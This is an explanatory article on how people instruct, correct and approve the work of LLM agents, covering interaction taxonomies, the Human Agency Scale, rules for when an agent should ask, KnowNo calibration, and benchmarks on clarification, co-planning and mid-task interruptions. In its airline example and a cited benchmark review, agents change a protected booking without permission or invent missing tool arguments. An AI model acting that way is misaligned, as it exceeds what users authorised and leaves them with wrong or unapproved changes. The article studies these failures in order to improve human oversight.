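# Human-agent coordination in LLM agent systems: how people instruct, correct and work alongside AI agents

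## What does it mean for a person and an LLM agent to work together on a task?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. An LLM agent is an LLM with access to tools, such as a web browser, a database or a command line, which it uses over many steps to reach a goal. Agents write and run software, handle customer requests and search the scientific literature, but rarely without any human involvement. People state the task, usually incompletely, and may correct the work partway through, enter a password or approve a payment. Human-agent coordination is the study and design of these arrangements. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines a human-agent system as one in which people actively supply information, feedback or control while an LLM agent works,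 to improve its performance, reliability and safety.

Zou and colleagues give three reasons to involve people: models produce plausible falsehoods, which do more damage when one action builds on another; agents can fail at long tasks; and they can cause harm in areas like finance and medicine. The first two reasons lose some force as models improve. But people also have information that even a more capable agent would lack and couldn't reliably infer, such as which cabin a passenger wants on a flight.

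### The agent's loop, and where a person can enter it

Suppose a passenger asks an airline's LLM agent to move a booking to the cheapest flight the next day. The agent plans to look up the booking, search for flights and change the ticket. It then issues a tool call, a structured command that software outside the model executes. The result, called an observation, is added to the model's input before it chooses the next step. This loop repeats until the agent judges the task finished or reaches a step limit.

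Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HAS-BENCH*, a benchmark of 397 tasks for agents that work with people, write this loop down in a form that covers the person too. At step $t$, each active participant $i$, human or agent, receives an observation

$$o_i^t = \mathcal{O}_i(s_t, h_t, \mathcal{G}),$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the shared environment (here, the airline's database), $h_t$ is the history of the interaction, and $\mathcal{G}$ is a graph of who may see, say and do what. The participant then acts, by sending a message, calling a tool or doing something on their own side. The state and the history change accordingly, and the next step begins. Much of the subject hangs on the small subscript in $\mathcal{O}_i$: the participants see different things. The agent can read the fares but has no view of the passenger's wishes, and the passenger is in the opposite position.

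A person can step in before the agent's first action, between actions or after the last one. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that operates a web browser, which shows all three points on one screen. The user types a task, and the agent returns a step-by-step plan that they can revise together. While the agent works, the user can watch the browser live. A written trace describes each action and links it to a screenshot, so the user can check later what happened.

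An agent can ask a person a question by making a tool call, just as it would to use any other tool. In HAS-Bench, the agent calls a special tool whose only effect is to pause the run. The surrounding software sends the request to the right person, collects the answer, writes it into the agent's memory, and resumes the run.

### Clarification, feedback and approval

People contribute to the work by stating requirements, by judging what the agent has produced, and by carrying out or authorising some of the steps. Wu and colleagues separate these contributions by the thing each acts on:

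- Clarification acts on the input. It settles missing, ambiguous or conflicting information before the agent commits to a plan or a tool call.
- Feedback acts on the output. A person evaluates, corrects or refines something that already exists, such as a plan, a draft or a partial result.
- Control acts on the action. It determines whether a step goes ahead, how, and by whose hand. Approval, a person's permission for a specific action before the agent takes it, belongs here, and so do vetoes, overrides and takeovers.

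Wu and colleagues classify each exchange by its effect, because the wording of a message is a poor guide to whether it is control, feedback or clarification. They check first whether the exchange governs the execution of an action, then whether it evaluates an existing product, and only then whether it supplies information. Telling an agent not to send an email is control if the email is about to go out. Telling it that the draft sounds too informal is feedback. If the agent asks which account to use, that is clarification, but if it asks the user to log in to the account, that is control, because the user then performs the step.

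Either side can start any of these exchanges. The agent may ask about the cabin, or the passenger may mention it unprompted. The agent may ask permission to change the ticket, or the passenger may step in and forbid it. When the agent has to start, the exchange fails if the agent doesn't recognise that it lacks information or permission; when the person has to start, it fails if they aren't paying attention at the right moment.

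### How much involvement: the Human Agency Scale

These categories describe the kind of participation but not the amount. To describe the amount, researchers commonly use the Human Agency Scale, which *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) introduced with levels labelled H1 to H5. Later work relabelled the levels A1 to A5 and named them.

| Level | Name | What the task needs |
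|---|---|---|
| A1 | Full automation | The agent handles the task entirely on its own. |
| A2 | Minimal human input | The agent needs a person only at a few key points. |
| A3 | Equal partnership | Person and agent work back and forth, and do better together than either would alone. |
| A4 | Agent-assisted | The agent needs substantial human input to complete the task. |
| A5 | Human-driven | The task depends on continuous human involvement. |

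Higher levels aren't better than lower ones. Shao and colleagues consider A1 and A2 suited to automation and the rest suited to augmentation, where the agent adds to what a person can do.

Between January and May 2025, 1,500 US workers answered a survey about tasks from their own jobs. Equal partnership with AI was the most wanted level of human involvement in 47 of the 104 occupations (45.2%). On 47.5% of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than AI experts thought technically necessary. Workers rated how much collaboration a task would *need* to be completed effectively, so their answers probably mix what they would like with what they believed AI could do at the time. The experts were rating the agents of early 2025.

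The scale's levels have been used in two different ways. Shao and colleagues use them to describe tasks, and a task sits at A3 only if the person and agent do better together than either does alone. Wu and colleagues use the levels as settings and run one task at A1, A3 and A4. An "equal partnership" in this second sense can perform badly, so it is possible to test how well it works.

### One booking, three arrangements

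Wu and colleagues illustrate the settings with the airline request. The passenger is a simulated user, played by a second language model that is given the private facts of the case, including that the passenger wants economy class although the existing ticket is for business. The opening request mentions only the cheapest flight on the day after.

At A1 the agent looks up the booking, keeps the business cabin and commits the change without asking any questions. It has chosen the wrong cabin and altered a protected record without permission. Guessing the right cabin would have fixed only the first mistake.

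At A3 the agent asks which cabin and flights the passenger wants, and the passenger asks for economy on two particular connecting flights. The agent shows a candidate itinerary, which the passenger confirms. It then asks for authorisation to change the booking, and writes to the database only after the passenger gives it. The run succeeds with one clarification, one round of feedback and one approval.

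At A4, the human takes a more active part and the threshold for involving them is lower. The run contains three clarifications (including one about the choice of airport), two rounds of feedback on price and dates, and two authorisations, one of them just to read the booking. It again ends with the right cabin and an authorised change, but takes 50% more turns than at A3.

The failure at A1 reveals less about the agent's judgement than the diagram suggests. At that setting, the software removes the tools for contacting people and doesn't show the agent that there is anyone to contact, so the agent can only guess or stop. Wu and colleagues recognise this problem and leave the airline tasks out when they step through the levels experimentally, because the customer holds key information from the start. The example does show clearly which exchange repairs which mistake, but it is a single case.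 Across the whole benchmark, the benefit of human participation varies with the model and the kind of task.

### Where these ideas come from

Most of these ideas are older than language models. In 1960 the psychologist and computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider proposed a "man-computer symbiosis". As *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) recounts, people would set the goals and evaluate the results, while computers did the routine work that prepares for a decision. This division of labour gives little guidance on when the machine should act unprompted.

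In 1999 Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, gave that question a precise answer. A mixed-initiative interface is one where either the user or the software can take the next step. His test system, LookOut, read the email that a user had just opened and estimated the probability $p$ that the user wanted to schedule something. Acting helps if the user has that goal and annoys if not. Write $b$ for the benefit of acting over not acting when the user does want the service, and $c$ for the cost of acting when the user doesn't. Acting has the higher expected utility when $pb > (1-p)c$, that is, when $p$ exceeds the threshold

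$$p^* = \frac{c}{b + c}.$$

If an unwanted action does as much harm as a wanted one does good, the software should be more than 50% sure that the user wants the action before it acts. If an unwanted action does nineteen times as much harm, the software should be more than 95% sure. When LookOut was less confident, it asked the user, and when even a question wasn't worth the interruption, it did nothing. Today's agents face the same choice when they could ask about the cabin or go ahead, although an LLM agent need not compute this probability explicitly.

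Horvitz considered one service at a time, whereas Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided a job into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing it). Each function can run anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. An airline could automate the search for flights completely and leave the choice to the passenger. A single number from A1 to A5 can't show that difference. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes human activity and doesn't merely replace it. The warning applies readily to LLM agents. For example, a passenger who no longer searches for flights has to judge a search that they didn't make.

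*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) argues that once two parties have divided a job, working together depends on their ability to predict each other's attitudes and actions. Their agreement to work together is mostly tacit. A companion article, *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues), describes the subtle signals that sustain it. Partners acknowledge a message, send back their reading of it, and indicate what they are about to do. An agent that replies "economy, tomorrow, two flights" before it acts on a booking is sending back its reading of the request, which gives the passenger a chance to catch a misreading before the booking is affected.

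*The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023), a survey by Xi and colleagues, contrasts an instructor-executor arrangement, where people give LLM agents instructions or feedback to carry out, with an equal partnership, where the agent participates as the person's equal. Constant instruction takes much effort and sometimes expertise, so for the first arrangement the survey suggests letting the agent work alone and ask for feedback only in certain circumstances. The equal partnership is more ambitious because the agent must understand other people's beliefs and intentions, negotiate and form joint plans. This involves much more than A3 in HAS-Bench, where the human by default mainly answers the agent's requests.

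In practice, the person still mostly instructs and the agent executes. *Humans' ALMANAC* (2026) describes many current agents as assistants that respond to instructions without actively inferring what their human partners intend as the work develops. *From Human-Human Collaboration to Human-Agent Collaboration* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes making agents resemble remote human colleagues, so that designers can draw on decades of research into trust, awareness and common ground among people who work at a distance. The paper is a workshop proposal for a research programme, which would still have to establish, among other things, whether findings about human colleagues apply to agents.

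### A taxonomy of human-agent systems

Two systems can both have "a human in the loop" and share almost nothing else. Zou and colleagues sort the differences into five components.

| Component | What it settles | Main options |
|---|---|---|
| Environment and profiling | Where the work happens and who takes part | Physical or simulated setting; one or several people; one or several agents; their roles and abilities |
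| Human feedback | What people convey, about how much of the work, and when | Evaluative, corrective, guidance or implicit; on the whole or on a part; before, during or after the task |
| Interaction type | How the parties' goals relate | Collaboration, competition, or a mixture of both |
| Orchestration | The order and timing of the work | In turns or in parallel; live or with delays |
| Communication | How information travels | Centralised, decentralised or hierarchical; by conversation, observation or a shared pool of messages |

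The feedback component has the most practical detail. Evaluative feedback, such as a rating or a choice between two answers, takes little effort to give but provides little information about what to fix. Corrective feedback, such as an edit to the agent's text, is clearer but takes more effort. Guidance covers instructions, demonstrations and critiques. Implicit feedback is what the agent infers from behaviour, such as what a user clicks or buys. Collecting it doesn't disturb anyone, but it is easy to misread. Zou and colleagues also distinguish "lazy" users, who offer little beyond a verdict, from "informative" ones, who explain, demonstrate or take over part of the task. A design that relies on detailed critique will get little from lazy users.

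Zou and colleagues use "feedback" more broadly than HAS-Bench does. They classify an instruction that a person volunteers before the work starts as guidance feedback, while Wu and colleagues classify it as clarification. Figures about "feedback" from different papers may therefore not describe the same thing.

Collaboration, by far the most common type of interaction, takes four forms. In delegation, the person gives instructions at the start and the agent carries them out. In supervision, the person watches the agent work and can intervene. In cooperation, each does part of the task, as when a robot holds a frame steady while a person guides its placement. Coordination means timing actions and avoiding conflict, as when a cleaning robot waits until the laboratory is empty. Cooperation and coordination overlap, since people who share a task usually have to time their parts as well. A single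 run can also pass through several forms. The rebooking at A3 begins as delegation and becomes supervision once the passenger reviews the itinerary. None of the five components specifies how much of the work the person does, so Zou and colleagues add the Human Agency Scale as a separate measure.

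## How does an agent find out what a person wants before it acts?

People rarely give an agent complete instructions. They may leave out facts that the agent cannot see, such as a truck that broke down this morning or a carer's certificate that has lapsed although the records still list it as valid. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) builds its benchmark, Ask2Decide, from such facts. People may also leave out constraints they know too well to mention, such as a van's limit of 60 crates.

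The person may also not have decided what they want yet. A traveller might realise that a six-hour layover is unacceptable only after seeing one in an itinerary. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) observe in *UserBench* that people often make a request before they have worked out their goal, then reveal their preferences gradually and indirectly. For example, someone who mentions a tightly packed schedule may be asking for a direct flight.

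Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, studied conversations between clients and freelance programmers on Upwork. When clients added requirements after the initial request, on average 69% of the additions came in the first quarter of the conversation. Early questions could plausibly have brought out most of those, but some of the later requirements may not have existed when the work began.

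### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose a request has two possible readings, and the agent gives the likelier one probability $p$. A wrong guess costs $L$, and a question costs $c$, mostly in the person's time and attention. If the agent acts on the likelier reading, it is wrong with probability $1-p$, so its expected loss is $(1-p)L$. If it asks and gets a correct answer, it loses only $c$. It should therefore ask when

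$$(1-p)L > c.$$

With $p = 0.7$, $L = 100$ and $c = 5$, the expected loss is 30 from guessing and 5 from asking, so the agent should ask. It should stop asking once $p$ exceeds $1 - c/L = 0.95$. If $L$ were 10, the expected loss from guessing would be 3, which is less than 5, so the agent should guess. Horvitz's threshold is for deciding whether software should act or do nothing, while this one is for deciding whether an agent that will act either way should ask first.

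The rule assumes that the answer tells the agent what the person wants. If only a fraction $r$ of answers do, and the agent otherwise acts on its guess, the condition becomes $r(1-p)L > c$. In the example, asking is still worthwhile as long as more than one answer in six tells the agent what it needs to know.

It is easy to concentrate on $p$ and forget $L$. An agent can be very unsure about a fact that makes no difference to what it should do, and then $L$ is zero and no question is worth asking. Tang and colleagues give this idea an exact form for planning problems. Let $\theta$ be the problem as the agent knows it, $\theta_h$ the same problem with the hidden fact $h$ added, and $\ell(x;\theta)$ the loss from plan $x$: 1 if nobody could carry the plan out, and otherwise its shortfall from the best possible plan as a proportion, up to a maximum of 1. The regret of not knowing $h$ is

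$$\Delta_h = \min_{x}\, \max\{\ell(x;\theta),\ \ell(x;\theta_h)\}.$$

A solver looks for the plan that does best in its worse case, and the regret is the loss that remains in that case. The calculation uses no probabilities, so regret measures how much a fact could matter, not how likely it is to be true. In a candy-blending task, the true price of glucose syrup cuts the best possible profit from \$3,250 to \$2,800, but the best blend stays the same. The regret is zero because no plan could have avoided the loss. The true price of maltose changes the best blend, and its regret is 0.093.

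The value of a fact also depends on what else the agent knows. In a task about planning shared rides, one vehicle has to return early. That fact has a regret of 0.353 for an agent that knows only the records, but 0.007 for one that knows every other hidden fact. A 25-minute limit on rides has a regret of 0 for the first agent and 0.141 for the second. So an agent can't rank its questions once at the start and ask them in that order.

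### KnowNo: a calibrated threshold for asking

An agent needs a trustworthy $p$ to apply the rule. The simplest approach is to have the model rate itself. In one prompt from *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent scores how much the request leaves open from 0 to 1, and must ask for clarification once the score reaches a set threshold. The prompt doesn't guarantee that a score of 0.5 means the same thing from one task to the next.

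Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, had already found a way to set the threshold from data. Their method, KnowNo, uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses a model's scores to build a set of answers with a chosen probability of containing the right one. Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is correct, and the probability it gives each letter serves as its confidence in that option.

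The calibration happens beforehand. Ren and colleagues collect $N$ example scenarios and label the correct option in each. For every example they compute $1 - \hat f(x_i)_{y_i}$, where $\hat f(x_i)_{y_i}$ is the model's confidence in the correct option $y_i$. This number is large when the model gave the right answer little credit. They choose a tolerable error rate $\epsilon$ and take $\hat q$ to be the $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil / N$ quantile of these numbers. In a new scenario $x$, the options that survive are

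$$C(x) = \{\, y : \hat f(x)_y \ge 1 - \hat q \,\}.$$

With 400 examples and $\epsilon = 0.15$, $\hat q$ is the 341st smallest of the 400 numbers. If $\hat q$ is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.6 and the metal bowl 0.3, the robot keeps both and asks which one the person wants. If the model gives them 0.9 and 0.05, the robot keeps only the plastic bowl and goes ahead.

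The robot is guaranteed to complete at least a share $1-\epsilon$ of new tasks, here 85%. Ren and colleagues tighten the threshold a little so that this holds, with 99% confidence, for the particular set of examples collected. For tasks with several steps, they score each run by its weakest step, which extends the guarantee to the whole sequence. The guarantee holds only if the new tasks come from the same distribution as the examples, the scene description is right, the robot can carry out the chosen step, and the person answers correctly. It applies to the average over tasks, so it gives no assurance about any single one.

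The guarantee holds however poor the model's confidence estimates are, but a worse model rules out fewer options, so the robot asks for help more often. On a set of kitchen tasks, KnowNo with Google's PaLM-2L asked for help in 67% of cases and planned correctly in 87%, compared with 62% without help. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain letters, it planned equally well but asked in 86% of cases. In a multi-step task where a robot arm sorted toy food, asking for help raised success from 38% to 74%, close to the 75% target, but the arm asked a person at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials.

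KnowNo also limits how often the robot errs, but not how serious the errors are. Putting a metal bowl in the microwave counts the same as putting a block on the wrong side of a dish. To follow the rule above, a designer would have to set different error rates for different kinds of action. The method also aims to keep the set of surviving options small, which isn't quite the same as minimising interruptions. In later work, *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends the approach to teams of robots, and *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) treats the user's attention as a limited budget of interruptions.

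### Do agents ask when they should?

Without such machinery, the model itself decides whether to ask. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 500 real software issues from a standard benchmark. One language model shortened each issue, removing important details, and another, which could see the original, played the user. In one experiment, the agent received either the full or the shortened issue, and the prompt encouraged questions to varying degrees. The neutral prompt only allowed them, while the strong one described them as critical to success.

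| Model | Neutral prompt: missed / needless | Strong prompt: missed / needless |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 8% | 18% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% / 0% | 10% / 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 46% | 6% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

"Missed" is the share of shortened issues on which the agent asked no questions, and "needless" is the share of full issues on which it asked at least one. Stronger encouragement to ask made Llama ask about nearly every issue and had no effect on Qwen. Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both measures.

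In a second experiment, the prompt required the models to ask questions, and every model solved more of the shortened issues than it did without contact with the user. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on the full issues, and Llama reached 54%. The number of questions mattered less than their content. Qwen asked about six questions per issue and Claude Sonnet 4 asked about four, but they got nearly the same amount of information. The Claude Sonnet models read the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there.

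UserBench has the agent plan travel for a simulated user, who hints at preferences when the agent asks about the right thing. Among eleven models from 2025, the best actively drew out 26% of the preferences when it could recommend only one option for each part of the trip. When agents could list several options and were scored on the best one, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.33 to 0.71, although it uncovered fewer preferences. It had listed more options instead of asking questions, leaving the user to choose among them.

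*PersonaCUABench* (2026) has agents operate a computer for many kinds of simulated users. On tasks that involve finding information, where users leave out the most, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarification question in 23% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%. No other model asked in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, only 24% concerned something the user had left out, while 53% concerned something the user had already stated. These models are now old, but agents still have this problem.

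In SWE-Clar, Li and colleagues turned 100 Upwork jobs, each worth at least \$4,000, into tasks in which an agent questions a simulated client and then builds the software without further contact. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks when it couldn't ask questions, 49% when it could, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 5%, 39% and 71% under the same conditions. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, completing 67% with questions. The agents were instructed to clarify the critical details, so the test measures how well they ask, not whether they notice the need. The client was also unusually reliable, because a second model checked its answers before the agent saw them. Even so, agents gave wrong answers on 3% to 6% of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained to them.

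Ask2Decide comes closest to testing the rule for asking, because it uses a solver to compute the value of each fact. Tang and colleagues pair each fact that changes the best plan with a "twin", a fact of the same form about another object that leaves the plan unchanged. An agent that could tell which facts mattered would ask about them far more often than about their twins. The three models that asked regularly learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the twins. On the large tasks this difference disappeared, and GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly eleven questions per task and learned 37% of the facts that mattered. Over all 43 tasks, its first plan was impossible to carry out 58% of the time. Its average loss was 0.60, compared with 0.03 when it was given every fact in advance, so it could solve the problems well enough when they were fully stated.

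The benchmark makes asking harder than it usually is because its simulated operator answers only questions about specific objects. An agent that asks "are there any other constraints?" learns nothing, whereas a real dispatcher might well reply with the driver's deadline. The rule prevents the agent from collecting everything with one question, but it also means the agent can't begin with a broad question, which would be sensible in practice.

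Nearly all these tests rely on simulated users, and Tang and colleagues examined how much that matters. Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions with one planning agent. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated operator. The agent's first plans failed less often with people (33%) than with the simulated operator (48%). After revisions, plans failed more often with people, though both rates were below 8%. Because simulation raised the failure rate at first and lowered it after revisions, there is no simple correction to apply to the other benchmarks.

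The timing of a question also matters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) varied when an agent received missing information. Information about the goal helped only in roughly the first 10% of a run, while information about inputs helped until about halfway through. In 300 sessions where models chose when to ask, they asked about goals far too late, and one model never asked at all. Asking everything at the start doesn't fully solve the problem, because some gaps appear only once the work is under way. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from the company Scale AI, contains only tasks with such gaps.

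Agents also seem to respond little to $L$. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave coding agents vague instructions for maintaining software in 69 families of tasks, and varied how clear the target was and how much damage a mistake could do. Unclear targets caused most of the actions on the wrong target. Cues about possible damage had only a weak effect on behaviour, whereas under the rule a larger loss should make an agent much more willing to ask. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews earlier benchmarks with compatible results, including one in which agents tended to invent missing arguments for a tool call when they should have asked for them.

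Prompting alone hasn't taught agents to ask good questions. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Li, Wu and Meng train a model with two rewards. The first teaches it how to ask, by measuring how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer under a fixed reference model. The second teaches it when to ask, and depends on whether the query was actually ambiguous. HiL-Bench scores agents on the harmonic mean of the share of their questions that are relevant and the share of gaps that they uncover, so an agent can't do well by asking about everything. Training a medium-sized model on a version of this score improved its questions and its success at the tasks, and the gains carried over to other domains.

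*CONTRA* (2026) searches broadly for possible questions and keeps those whose answers would change the program's behaviour, which avoids relying on the model's own judgement. When limited to five questions, it balanced necessary and unnecessary ones better than three other methods did, with all four coding agents tested. The filter is similar to the zero-regret test, under which a question isn't worth the interruption if its answer changes nothing.

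### Planning together

To ask a good question, an agent has to realise what it doesn't know. Showing the person a draft plan demands less of the agent, because the person can see its assumptions and spot the wrong ones. In co-planning, the person and agent write and revise the plan together before carrying it out. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants a charger for a Surface laptop. The agent plans to look on Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells it. The request wasn't ambiguous, so an agent that checked only for ambiguity would have had no reason to ask.

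In Magentic-UI a lead agent, the Orchestrator, runs the process and assigns work to other agents:

1. It judges whether the task is clear, and asks a directed question if not.
2. It writes a plan as a list of steps, and may search the web or consult saved plans to do so. Each step has a title, a description of the details, and the name of the agent that will carry it out. For a spreadsheet of recent research papers, the first step sends a browsing agent to find the papers and the second has a coding agent build the file.
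3. The user edits the steps directly, comments in a message, or asks for a new plan. The Orchestrator revises the plan accordingly, and this repeats as often as the user likes.
4. Work starts only when the user presses "Accept Plan" or types "accept".
5. During execution, the Orchestrator checks at every round whether the current step is complete and whether the plan still holds. If it doesn't, the Orchestrator drafts a new one and goes back to the user for approval.

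Mozannar and colleagues chose plain language for the plan's steps because more people can read it than can read a program. This made the plans somewhat less flexible, since a program could express loops and conditions.

Twelve people with some experience of agents tried the system for an hour each. They often edited the plan before the agent executed it, mostly to add their own preferences, and one found it easier to correct a plan than to write one. Others complained that the plans were wordy or that the agent ignored their edits. Several found it excessive to approve a new plan they had just requested.

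On 162 general research questions, the agent's success rate rose from 30% alone to 52% with a simulated user who had side information about each task. It is unknown how much of this gain came from planning, because the user not only gave feedback on the plan but also helped when the agent got stuck and supplied an answer whenever the agent failed to produce one, which happened in 18% of tasks.

Cocoa, an earlier system for scientific research, has a similar plan editor, in which each step can go to the person or the agent. According to Mozannar and colleagues, the agent cannot decide during execution to hand a step to the user, and the plan doesn't change outside the planning phase. This works better when a researcher knows in advance which steps need their judgement than when a task is full of surprises.

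Longer plans for several agents are harder to edit. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) represents the plan as a graph whose links show which steps need the output of others. Thirteen people from an industrial research lab repaired faulty plans with two versions of an editing tool. The basic version let them change single steps by hand or send feedback on the whole plan. The advanced version added feedback on a selected part and commands to merge or split steps. It saved some effort, but participants produced slightly better plans with the basic version.

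A separate test on 1,150 deliberately broken plans suggests why feedback on part of a plan can disappoint. When the model revised only the selected part, the rest stayed intact and the new part nearly always connected to it. But for most kinds of repair, the result was further from the structure of the correct plan than a full rewrite was. On arithmetic problems, the model's full rewrites led to the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 55% for its partial revisions. Users still had reason to fear full rewrites, which one compared to rolling dice, because a rewrite could undo something that already worked.

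Ten of the thirteen participants inspected the plan thoroughly before running anything. As the session went on, they trusted the automatic editing tools more and checked less, and tired participants accepted results that merely looked plausible. The group was small and unusually familiar with language models, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown. A study of everyday assistants by Gaole He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) similarly found that involving people in planning did not by itself lead them to trust the agent when it was right and doubt it when it was wrong, so a person can improve a plan and still misjudge whether it will work.

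### Who decides what in practice

Most people who use coding agents have no plan editor and settle such matters in conversation. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The study used a language model to identify the meaningful decisions in each session's transcript and attribute each one to the person or to Claude. Planning decisions cover what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions include which files to change and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

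Claude still made about 30% of the decisions about what to do. The figures don't separate the choices that people were happy to hand over from those Claude made because nobody had expressed a preference, which are the kind of guess the benchmarks penalise. When Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per user message, compared with 8 when the user kept control of execution, so a wrong guess could affect more actions before anyone saw it.

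A model also rated each person's expertise in the task, and people with more expertise succeeded more often. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the person had achieved their aim and there was hard evidence of it, such as a passing test. Among sessions of similar type, value and date, 15% of those with novices were verified successes, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code written 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

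Because models judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, some of this link could be an artefact. A person whose session goes smoothly has more chances to look like an expert. Requiring hard evidence reduces the problem, though explicit confirmation from the user also counted. Anthropic reports that its classifiers agreed with a stronger model on most sessions, which still leaves room for many errors.

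Expertise here means knowledge of the task rather than skill at programming. People in software occupations reached verified success in 30% of their sessions and everyone else in 26%, a much smaller gap than the one between novices and the rest. Anthropic's example is an accountant who has never used Python but can state exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce, and who notices when it mishandles a case at the end of the month. The accountant's first message can supply much of what an agent would otherwise have to ask about, and the accountant can recognise the agent's wrong guesses.

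## How do people steer an agent while it is working?

An accountant who spots an agent's wrong guess can wait for the agent to finish or step in straight away. Stepping in saves work if the agent would otherwise build on the mistake. It requires the agent to show what it is doing, through a progress message, a trace or a live view of the browser, and the person to have a way to correct it, add a requirement or cancel the task.

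### What happens when a message arrives

Suppose the airline's agent is comparing flights for tomorrow when the passenger writes that they meant Friday. The software around the model lets the current tool call finish or cuts it off, then adds the message to the agent's context, the text the model reads before choosing each step. The new message doesn't erase anything, so the context still contains the original request, the fares found for tomorrow and the plan to book the cheapest one.

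The agent therefore has to work out which parts of its plan are now out of date. It must search again, but it can keep the booking reference and the choice of cabin. If it has already changed the ticket, it also has to reverse the change, which may cost a fee or be impossible. Irreversible actions seem to be rare. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified only 0.8% of the tool calls made by customers' agents as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It classified each call separately, though, and a reversible action may still be expensive to undo.

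*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an agent failing to adapt when a user changes a request mid-task. The agent was comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University and had already entered a starting point in an online map when the user added that the trip should start from Randyland, in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the "From" field and reported times for the wrong journey. In a successful run, it changed the field and recalculated the route before answering.

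### When users change their minds

The example comes from InterruptBench, which Zou, Miao and colleagues built from 165 web tasks involving shopping, maps, a forum, code hosting and managing an online shop. For each task, a language model rewrote the request to be incomplete, mistaken or too restrictive, then wrote a later message to fix it, called an addition, revision or retraction. The correct answer is the same as in the original task, and the researchers checked by hand that the agent needed the message to solve the task.

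To time the interruption, they first ran the agent on the flawed request to the end and counted its actions. They then replayed the run, inserted the message after 60% of those actions, and let the agent continue. The table shows the share of tasks each of four of the six models completed without and with the message. In both cases, a run counts as successful only if it satisfies the final request.

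| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% → 55% | 2% → 54% | 30% → 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% → 44% | 4% → 41% | 26% → 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% → 30% | 2% → 26% | 16% → 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% → 22% | 2% → 18% | 13% → 19% |

The agents clearly used the messages, mostly within ten actions of receiving them. But even Opus 4.5 failed almost half the tasks after it had all the information it needed. The figures don't show how many of those failures the interruption caused, because the comparison runs never received the missing information. An agent given the full request at the start would presumably have failed some of these tasks too.

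A second experiment, in which the request took three separate messages to correct, shows the drawback more clearly. Opus 4.5 completed 42% of the tasks after receiving all three, compared with 52% to 55% after a single message, even though it had the complete request by the end in both cases. Either the extra messages were harder to combine, or the initial request was so far off that the agent had more work to redo.

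Interruptions can also do harm. When the user sent a message withdrawing a requirement, each model failed between 5 and 10 tasks that it had completed without the message. Mistral Large 3 failed 10 of the 21 tasks it had completed without it. Some of these failures are probably due to chance, since an agent can complete a task on one run and fail it on the next.

Interrupting as early as possible may not always be best. Opus 4.5 completed 47% of tasks when an addition arrived a fifth of the way through and 57% when it arrived four fifths of the way through. Sonnet 4.5 completed 47% with the early addition and 42% with the late one. Zou, Miao and colleagues suggest that stronger models can reuse their earlier work while weaker ones are hindered by stale state. Sonnet's drop is only eight tasks, so it is weak evidence that stale state hinders weaker models. All six models tested are from 2025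 or earlier, and current ones may handle interruptions better.

### Which step went wrong?

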